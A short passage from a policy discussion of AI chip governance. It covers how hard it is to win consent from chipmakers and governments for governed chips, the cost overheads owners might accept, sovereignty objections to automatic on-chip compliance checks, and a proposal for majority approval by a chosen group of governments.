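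AI can help least with obtaining consent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility, and suggests winning over chipmakers by letting them export governed chips more widely. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would typically accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent, or about 5 percent if regulations required it. Other countries may object more to the control than to the cost. According to Ansari, the designers of the guarantee processor think fully automatic compliance checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. They propose requiring a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve certain operations, but nobody has worked out the details yet.
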